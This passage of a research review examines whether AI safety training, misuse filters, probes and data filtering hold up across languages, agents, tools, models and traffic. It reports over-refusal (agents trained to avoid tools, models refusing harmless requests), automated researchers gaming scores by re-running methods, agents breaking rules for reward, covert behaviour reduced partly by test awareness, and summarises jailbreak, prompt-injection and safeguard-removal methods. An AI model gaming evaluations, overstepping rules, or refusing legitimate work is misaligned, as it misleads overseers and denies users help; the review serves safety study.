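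Chen and colleagues also ran open-ended audits with Petri. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. The audits share no format or scenarios with the benchmarks, which makes them the more demanding test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots could have affected the scenarios and the ratings.

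The training probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten faults, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but each ability test had only 200 to 300 questions, so they missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain them all.

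### Choosing the best of many methods

The automated researchers tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault, and the headline scores come from the best of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores too high, because a top score probably reflects luck as well as the quality of the method.

Suppose 150 methods each give safe answers half the time. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 2.6 standard errors, or 9 points, above that method's true rate.

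If the methods do differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of the methods' true scores and *s* the standard error of each measurement. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is, on average,

σ²/(σ² + *s*²).

If σ is 5 points and *s* is 3.5, about two thirds of the top method's apparent lead over the average is real. The top scorer among 150 methods would typically appear 16 points better than the average method but actually be about 11 points better.

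Some of the automated researchers tried to exploit random variation in scores by re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a better result. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed. One automated researcher described it in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Testing the winning method on new questions removes the luck from its score, as long as nobody uses those questions to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. Choosing the best of three equally good methods would inflate a 200-question score by about 3 points, far less than choosing the best of 150. They therefore treat the hidden benchmark as a validation set for that choice, and the audits as the test, because the audits played no part in choosing the method.

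Selection also affects their comparison with people. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. But each comparison sets the best of about 150 automated attempts against the best of about four human ideas, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

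A method can also be better on one benchmark and useless elsewhere. When a team of automated researchers optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that it made the model slightly worse. These differences are much too large to be luck. Three larger teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. On the tests that a team had not optimised, its best method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

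Adding more questions from the same benchmark would reduce the role of luck but not specialisation to that benchmark. Adding a different benchmark is more useful, just as adding a different setting is. The main experiment used three to five benchmarks for each fault, which is probably why its methods carried over.

The method with the highest benchmark score may not produce the safest model. When Chen and colleagues audited methods for reducing deception, the original model had an average risk rating of 7.5. A method near the bottom of the benchmark ranking raised it to 8.1, one near the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the rating by 6.2 points and the top-ranked method by 6.6. With only four methods for each of two faults, it isn't clear whether further benchmark gains stop helping or just help more slowly.

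### New languages

Translation changes almost every word of a prompt but can leave the request the same. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Language models often refuse to translate such requests, so the researchers replaced the harmful words with blanks, had a model translate the rest, and then filled the blanks in the new language. They also made a localised version, which used local groups, places or events where these fitted, and put some of the localised requests inside jailbreaks. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of requests each one complied with.

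| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Localised, in a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

A developer choosing between Olmo and Llama on their English results would have picked Olmo, which is less safe in other languages. Olmo gave no harmful responses to 200 English requests, so by the rule of three its English harm rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain its 13.7% harm rate after translation. Translation hardly changed Apertus v1.5's harm rate, but jailbreaks raised it, so testing that model in 60 languages without jailbreaks would have missed most of its harmful responses.

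The study measures how safe the models are, which doesn't show how well their safety training carries over. Measuring that would require knowing how often each model complied with harmful requests in each language before safety training. Olmo's safety training may have had less effect in other languages, or Olmo may have been more willing to comply in them to begin with. Llama's better results outside English could reflect a weaker grasp of those languages, since a muddled answer may not count as harmful.

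Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on their multilingual data, and report that this made the models more resistant to attacks in multilingual tests and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Training only on widely used languages seems to work less well. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), models trained that way did consistently worse on two safety benchmarks than models whose training also included languages with less available text. The remaining problem could be small, though, because one of the models trained only on widely used languages, Gemma-2-9B, had an attack success rate of 1.16% on one of the benchmarks.

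Some researchers have looked inside models for the reason. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and the average difference between its lists for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the model's internal state makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. An earlier study found that a direction taken from one language controlled refusal almost perfectly in others, which suggested that models learn a single refusal mechanism for all languages. But transfer was limited in Yoruba, the only language in that study with very little training text.

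Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended tests of refusal directions to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model at least partly refused harmful requests worked broadly across languages, but those from languages in which it mostly complied did not reliably control refusal in any language. She concludes that transfer is a matter of degree, and that speakers of the languages with the least text may be less protected. The evidence comes from one model, but it fits the finding that training only on widely used languages works less well.

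### From chat to agents

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information, stores its notes and carries out its commands. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that good behaviour in a model without a scaffold does not necessarily carry over to an agent built on it. The paper mainly criticises tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, but it applies the same argument to safety training, because most of that training uses a short text prompt and a choice between two answers.

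Agent tasks differ from chat in four ways. An agent receives a stream of emails, files and search results in which nobody has pointed out the moral issue. Its outputs are actions, many of which look harmless until they are considered together. It works through many steps, so an early mistake can affect later ones. The scaffold also prompts it to plan and remember, which changes how it reaches a decision. A model that has learned to refuse when a user asks it to steal data may never face such a request as an agent. It may instead come across a password while looking for something else.

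These differences are a reason to doubt that safety training carries over, but they don't show that it fails to. The most direct evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training based on human ratings. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite studies in which models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and say that nobody knows how large the gap between chat and agentic behavior usually is.

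There is also some evidence against a strong version of their claim. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the automated researchers optimised performance on text-based prompt-injection benchmarks, and the winning method still improved the model's behaviour on the hidden benchmark with tools. However, the hidden tests for power seeking and reward hacking used text-adventure games with fixed choices, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count as a questionnaire, so success in those two tests is weak evidence of what an agent would do.

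Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support giving models safety training as agents, but they point out that customers can build scaffolds the developer has never seen. It would therefore still be unclear whether safety training in one scaffold carries over to another.

### New tools, rules and attacks

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a defence on one kind of tool and tested it on others. The defence targets attacks that spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking requests. For example, the first request asks for a function that returns a delete command, the second asks for one that returns the location of all the files, and the last asks the agent to combine and run them. The defence is a small add-on that condenses the conversation so far into a signal and feeds it to the model before each action, leaving the model itself unchanged.

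The training used 55 tasks about files. The researchers tested the defence on 295 tasks in eight other settings, including databases, a code-hosting site and online shops. They also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attack comes from text that the agent reads rather than from the user.

| Model | Attack success with unseen tools | Relative reduction | Attack success on AgentDojo | Relative reduction |
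|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% → 6.1% | 90% | 20.7% → 13.1% | 37% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% → 0.0% | 100% | 17.1% → 11.8% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 89% | 4.1% → 3.5% | 15% |

The protection carried over almost completely to new tools, but much less to a new kind of attack. The eight new settings used the same methods of splitting up a harmful job as the training tasks did, so the add-on may have learned to recognise those methods. Which defence looks best also depends on the test. Another defence, MAGE, adapted on the same 55 tasks, let through 16% to 34% of attacks with the unseen tools but only about 1% on AgentDojo, though agents using MAGE also completed fewer legitimate tasks there.

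Dai and colleagues report no refusals in 50 harmless tasks. By the rule of three, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 6%.

*ToolHazard* (2026) reports better transfer to AgentDojo for two small models trained as agents. During training, an agent got full marks only if it finished the task without obeying the attacker, and doing nothing counted as failing the task. The trained models also resisted kinds of attack that weren't in their training.

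Sometimes an agent breaks a rule without any attacker involved, because doing so gets more work done. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on jobs it could finish faster by making more external requests than its instructions allowed. One version of the model was trained with a reward for work done, and another with the same reward minus a penalty of 1 if it broke a rule at any point. In theory, such a penalty makes obedience the better strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. Each version made 48 attempts under a tight limit and 48 under a looser one.

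| | Original model | Reward for work only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule under the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the job within the rules under the tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Lawfully used the extra allowance under the looser limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The penalty raised safe completion by 19 points relative to the original model, but by 67 points relative to the version trained without it, because rewarding work alone had taught that version to cheat. Most of Shen's figures for transfer use the second comparison, so they partly measure damage that the penalty prevented during training. That comparison is right for a developer who is going to train the agent to do more work anyway, but it overstates the benefit for one who could leave the model as it is.

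The penalty still reduced profitable cheating relative to both of the other versions when Shen reworded the permission, and when each account had its own limit instead of a shared one. In a harder test, the model trained only on a software-repair task, where it could cheat by publishing misleading test reports, and then had to allocate scarce resources. Profitable violations on the allocation task fell from 45.2% to 27.4% of 62 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 1 to 34 points, so the effect could be anywhere from very small to large.

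Shen also tested the resource-trained models on tasks where the rules change partway through, for example when a new standard makes an earlier approval invalid. Safe completion was 53.1% without the penalty and 89.1% with it. When the tasks combined changing rules with changing permissions, the gain was only 10.9 percentage points. The rules were in the instructions for all these tasks, so the results show little about whether an agent would respect an unwritten rule.

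### New models and later training

Saying that safety training "works on a larger model" can mean that the same training recipe works when applied to another model, or that behaviour trained into one model survives when that model changes. Most evidence concerns the recipe. Chen and colleagues re-ran the selected method for each fault on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the hidden benchmark held up. The larger model came from the same family as the small one in six cases and from a different family in four, such as the step from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a 14-billion-parameter Phi.

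None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the results for larger production models are less clear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, from 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as it could.

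The best automated method scored 0.97 on the chat tasks used for the search, compared with 0.23 for existing methods that two human researchers had spent seven days tuning. It then scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. Both methods had done very well on chat, but their chat scores did not predict how differently they would affect coding.

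Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests this may be because it used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea. That is possible, since a non-significant result doesn't show that the method has no effect. But Anthropic also says that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

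On Llama-3.1-8B, the *A3* procedure still found a safe compromise between reducing sycophancy and preserving general abilities, but most of its benefit disappeared. Sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 points. The model lost its general abilities easily, so A3 used 85% of the training data to preserve them and only 15% to reduce sycophancy. When Llama was instead trained on a random mix of data with the settings that had suited Qwen, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%.

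Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But Petri both guided the search and provided the final score, so this result lacks the independent check that the audits provided for the smaller models.

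Developers also continue training a model after fixing a fault, and the later training may undo the fix. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in agents that could cause harm while carrying out legitimate requests. After training for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gains remained, although the researchers had expected to lose most of them, based on earlier work on chat models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

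### A general disposition or a surface rule

When safety training carries over, one explanation is that the model has acquired a general disposition, such as not helping people to cause harm. When it doesn't, the model may have learned a rule tied to surface features of the training prompts, such as certain words, a language or a chat format. The two explanations make different predictions when the surface and the harm vary separately. For a model trained to refuse requests about poisoning people, the test might look like this:

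| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the training prompts | How to poison a neighbour | How to keep a dog away from rat poison |
| Doesn't resemble them | How to loosen a neighbour's brakes | How to bake a cake |

A model with the general disposition refuses both requests in the harmful column, while a model with the surface rule refuses both in the top row. The two models respond differently only to the dog and brakes requests, so an experiment must include both to tell the models apart. Many held-out tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

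Optimising for a benchmark often favours methods that make a model refuse too many harmless requests. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the methods they rejected for this reason closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58%.

The same can happen to agents. The developers of AgentAlign, a safety-training method for agents, had reported little loss of usefulness. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the agent had to complete several steps with exactly the right commands. The small model Qwen3-4B succeeded on 64% of these tasks before AgentAlign training and 17% after. The model had apparently learned to avoid using tools, which prevents harm in any setting but makes the agent useless.

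Neuwinger and colleagues also made harmless versions of the harmful requests by filling the same blanks with innocent words. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models, complied with only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it relies partly on surface features. The true rate of mistaken refusals may be lower, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

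Shen's two limits give a cleaner comparison because they change the permission but not the job or the reward. The model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, more often than the original model did. A model that had only learned to make fewer external requests would not have responded to the looser limit, so this one had learned to act on the stated permission, at least in tasks of this kind.

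Training data can use the same idea. In Chen and colleagues' study, one automated researcher proposed a way to stop a model from repeating falsehoods under pressure. Training the model to ignore whatever the user added would also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions. The proposed method instead used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the user's added statement was true, so that no surface feature could separate the two cases. The right response was to correct the false statement and agree with the true one.

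A tendency can also carry over when the training examples show no visible trace of it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B originally leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs. After training on records of a misbehaving agent using tools, it did so in about 24%, and filtering out the harmful actions beforehand made no difference. Some of the agent's disposition seems to have passed through the innocent examples, but more than half of the increase may have come from the tool-use training itself, since training on records that were harmless from the start also raised the rate, to 15.5%. Tests found no scheming in any version, which suggests that whatever the model learned was narrow.

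The two explanations are the ends of a scale. The model in Anthropic's reward-hacking study may fall between them, having learned something general about chat that it didn't apply to agentic work. A model can also learn to behave well when it thinks it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training models to reason about written rules against covert action before they act. Covert behaviour fell substantially, including on tasks unlike those in training. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore depend on models recognising a test, which they could do even when its tasks, languages or tools differ from those in training.

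## Do filters and other misuse safeguards hold when traffic and users change?

Safety training changes the model, while a filter checks the model's inputs or outputs. A filter can become less reliable even if neither it nor the model changes. If a company that sold its assistant to florists begins selling it to network engineers, the filter will receive many more requests about passwords and break-ins. Nearly all will be innocent, but the filter will probably raise more false alarms.

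### Scores and thresholds

Most filters are classifiers that score how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. The company picks a threshold, and the filter flags or blocks anything that scores above it. Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples. Others are general language models with written instructions for judging requests, and these models are expensive to run on every message.

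A probe is a much cheaper classifier that reuses calculations the main model has already made. As the model reads a request, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over the *n* tokens in the request:

score = (1/*n*) Σ_j *w* · *x*_j.

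Here *x*_j is the list of activations for token *j*, and *w* is the list of weights. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on requests already labelled harmful or harmless.

The threshold is fixed, but the scores depend on what people write. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of harmless requests and misses 2.8% of harmful ones. When the network engineers arrive, their harmless requests score higher, centred on 1, and the filter flags 1.8% of them. Raising the threshold to 4.09 brings that rate back to 0.1%, but the filter then misses 18% of harmful requests.

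### When harmful requests are rare

Even if both error rates stay the same, most alarms can be false when harmful requests are rare, as on the timetable assistant. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For 10 million requests, the results would be:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
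|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

If each alarm took five minutes to review, staff on the last service would spend about 840 hours finding 90 harmful requests. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 330,000 harmless test requests with no false alarms.

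The company can count false alarms in new traffic by checking the requests the filter flags. Misses are much harder to count. Ten harmful requests got through on the last service, and a random sample of 100,000 unflagged requests would most likely contain none of them. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50%, the staff would find 50 harmful requests among those flagged instead of 90, but they couldn't tell whether the filter had got worse or people had made fewer harmful requests.

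### Google DeepMind's test of probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes cope with such changes. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard because people who defend networks ask about many of the same things as attackers.

They trained most of the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of traffic. One test used very long prompts, mostly code, and its harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten to be harder to detect. The table compares the simplest probe, the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself used as a classifier.

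| | Simplest probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
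| Missed, rewritten attacks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, probably because it averages over all the tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens contributes only 1/18,000 of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the harmless code around a request can't dilute the score.

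Using the highest result makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because they have more chances to cross the threshold. If each run of ten tokens independently had a one in a million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 900,000 runs would cross it 59% of the time. Another design, which used the highest-scoring individual tokens, caught every attack in long prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

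Kramár and colleagues also trained one probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts, because its designers knew how the traffic it would face would differ from its training data and why that would matter. Preparing for long prompts gave little protection against multi-turn attacks. Neither approach solved these, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 29% of them.

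The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, but it missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, both when choosing thresholds and when calculating the overall error. That weighting is reasonable when nearly all traffic is innocent, but it makes the overall error a poor measure of how well the probe would detect attacks. Other attacks may be harder to detect than the rewritten ones, because the model that wrote them had no feedback on what worked. However, a more elaborate method with feedback was not significantly better.

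The researchers also combined the two kinds of classifier, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, at a small fraction of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, but the margins of error were wide. Attackers could also exploit the combination, because a harmful request that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches Flash.

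Google has since used probes in its public Gemini products, and this research informed their design. But the published error rates come from test sets, some of them small. The selected probe wrongly flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. All the classifiers' scores on that test are multiples of 1/61, so the test probably had 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. The true rate could be from about 6% to 22%.

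### Average risk and worst-case risk

Against attackers who search for its weaknesses, a filter that rarely fails on average may fail every time. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of harmful requests that take the form *x*, and ℓ(*x*) the chance that a request of that form gets through. The average risk is

Σ_x *D*(*x*) ℓ(*x*),

while the worst-case risk over a set of possible requests *A* is

max ℓ(*x*), for *x* in *A*.

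If harmful requests are spread evenly over 10,000 forms and a filter always catches all but one of them, the average risk that a harmful request gets through is 0.01%. The worst-case risk is 100%, because the remaining form always gets through. An attacker who finds that form can use it every time and tell other people about it.

When traffic drifts without anyone intending it, a filter's average miss rate can still be useful. Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and no form of request becomes more than three times as common as before. Each form's contribution to the miss rate can at most triple, so the new miss rate is at most 3%. This reasoning fails for attackers, because a form that nobody used last month may account for all of next month's attacks.

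A worst-case guarantee avoids assumptions about how often each request occurs, but it applies only to the set *A*. For example, a tester might take one harmful request of 20 words, list ten substitutes for each word, and run the filter on all of the roughly 1.16 million versions with up to three changed words. If the filter caught every one, no attacker could succeed with any of those versions. Allowing a fourth changed word increases the set to nearly 50 million versions, but the set still leaves out translations of the request into other languages, such as Swahili. Enlarging *A* can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it, so a guarantee for a small set puts no upper limit on the risk over a larger one.

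A model that accepts almost any text has too many possible inputs to check them all, so it is more practical to measure how much work it takes to find a harmful request that gets past the safeguards.

### Adaptive testing and bug bounties

In adaptive testing, the tester knows how the safeguard works and adjusts the attack to it, as a serious attacker would. Published defences have often done much worse under adaptive testing than in the tests their developers reported. A failed attack is stronger evidence that a safeguard works when the tester had more skill, time and access.

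The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, lists several ways to test safeguards, including internal teams, outside testers and bug bounties. In a bug bounty, the company pays anyone who reports a way past the safeguard. Bounties bring in people with different skills from the company's own testers and can continue after release, as the model and its users change.

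An unclaimed $20,000 bounty is hard to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong, or skilled people may have had better-paid work or been unwilling to share what they had found. The number of successful reports is also a poor measure of how risk changes over time, because it rises when the company offers larger prizes or invites more people. To compare two rounds, a company would need to know how many people took part, how long they worked and how skilled they were.

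### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures safeguards by how much time experts need to get past them. AISI looks for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request. By then, it had found one for every system it had tested. These attacks got answers that broke the company's rules about as reliably as asking a similar model with no safeguards.

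In the best-known comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological misuse safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

That description is too broad to rest on a comparison of two systems. AISI itself found that basic attacks still worked on some recent systems, and that progress was much more limited outside biological misuse. Even within a single system, safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to break. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

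The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert got past the first system using a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. The second system required a new attack. If that attack became public, the next person might need only minutes to get past the same safeguard. A company that hosts its own model could then try to block the attack, but nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model.

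The difference could also partly reflect luck. If each time comes from a single search, and the expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, then search times vary so much that a 40-fold difference is consistent with a true ratio of average search times anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600 (95% confidence interval). The second system was probably harder to break, but two searches are too few to tell how much harder.

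Measurements of the effort needed to jailbreak a system may also become out of date. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For an attacker with such a program, the main obstacles are computing time and the risk of being noticed. Effort figures, like attack success rates, are comparable only if the testers had similar tools, knowledge and access, and used the same definition of success.

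Expert effort is still a useful measure, because many people who might misuse a model lack an expert's skill or won't spend seven hours on it. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse while society prepares, even though they can't prevent all of it. Expert effort doesn't measure how much harm the delay prevents.

### When other people can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) calls for safeguards that withstand attackers who modify the model's weights. Developers can try this by filtering the training data or by applying unlearning to the finished model, which takes much less compute than training a new one.

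To test durability, researchers retrain the protected model and measure how quickly the missing ability returns. They need to compare the protected model with an unprotected model of the same size, because the ability has fully returned only when the two perform equally well. The result depends on how much data and computing power the researchers use and how many retraining methods they try.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Their strictest filter searched for words related to biological threats and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Another version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. They compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

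The researchers measured knowledge related to biological weapons with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could therefore appear to regain dangerous knowledge just by learning to guess, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Before any retraining, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. When the researchers retrained the models on biology papers, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Customers often retrain open models for legitimate purposes, and ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

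Filtered models could still use information missing from their training data when the prompt included a passage containing it, while models with circuit breaking usually couldn't. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A filtered model may therefore be much safer without web search than with it, though users who can search the web could also do so without the model.

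Claims of durability have not always held up in later tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented a method meant to withstand hundreds of steps of retraining. Later evaluations cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that the method resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

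### Filtering in protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering is also durable in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. The researchers, several of them at AISI, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models, then retrained filtered models on the removed proteins.

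In the largest model, the filter clearly reduced the accuracy of predictions about mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed accuracy on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones.

Retraining restored the lost performance at every model size. Computing for the hardest group of viral proteins to recover cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, about $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in the 6.9-billion-parameter language models would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model.

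These results are consistent with those of O'Brien and colleagues. Filtering can make retraining more than ten times as expensive as another safeguard would, but still cheap. Whether that is durable enough depends on the attacker. A cost of $100 would hardly stop anyone with the necessary data and skill, but cost could be a greater deterrent for much larger models, since it rose with model size.

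Attackers may also come to need less skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. It concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them outright. A safeguard that holds up against novices today may hold up less well once they have better coding assistants, even if the protected model stays the same.

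The filter's average effect can also be misleading about particular viruses. One viral family accounted for most of the measured effect, and for some others the effect on predicting mutations was close to zero. A regulator worried about one of those viruses could not rely on the average. The study trained each model only once and used a single model design, and its scores measure prediction accuracy, not the ability to cause harm.

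Even retraining on permitted data restored some of the ability that filtering had removed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved, so a gap remained. Retraining on Wikipedia had restored nothing in the language models, but Wikipedia is much further from biological weapons than ordinary proteins are from viral ones. A test of harmless retraining therefore needs to include data from closely related fields, which many legitimate users will have.

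Retraining would be harder if attackers couldn't get the missing data. Models trained without only some groups of viruses mostly did worse on those groups and not on others, so training on other viruses was a poor substitute. But the data for most of the proteins in this study are already public, so restricting access is more realistic for new data that nobody has released.

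## Do fairness corrections and human review carry over between institutions?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program gets the software the developer tested, but its patients and doctors are different. This matters a great deal for fairness corrections and human review. A fairness correction changes a system's training data, internal workings or thresholds to make its errors more equal between groups of people. In human review, a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it.

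### Equal error rates and case mix

One common fairness criterion, equal opportunity, requires that the program miss the same share of people who have a disease in each group. Equalized odds also requires that the false-alarm rate among healthy people be the same in each group.

Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses 5% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, in both men and women. At Hospital A, 80% of the sick men have severe disease but only 50% of the sick women do, perhaps because women there see a doctor sooner. The program therefore misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of the sick men and 17.5% of the sick women. The developer lowers the threshold for women so that the program misses only 2% of their severe cases and 18% of their mild ones, which brings their overall miss rate down to 10%. Hospital B then installs the corrected program, but half of its sick men and half of its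 sick women have severe disease. The program now misses 17.5% of the sick men and 10% of the sick women there, whereas the uncorrected version would have missed 17.5% of both.

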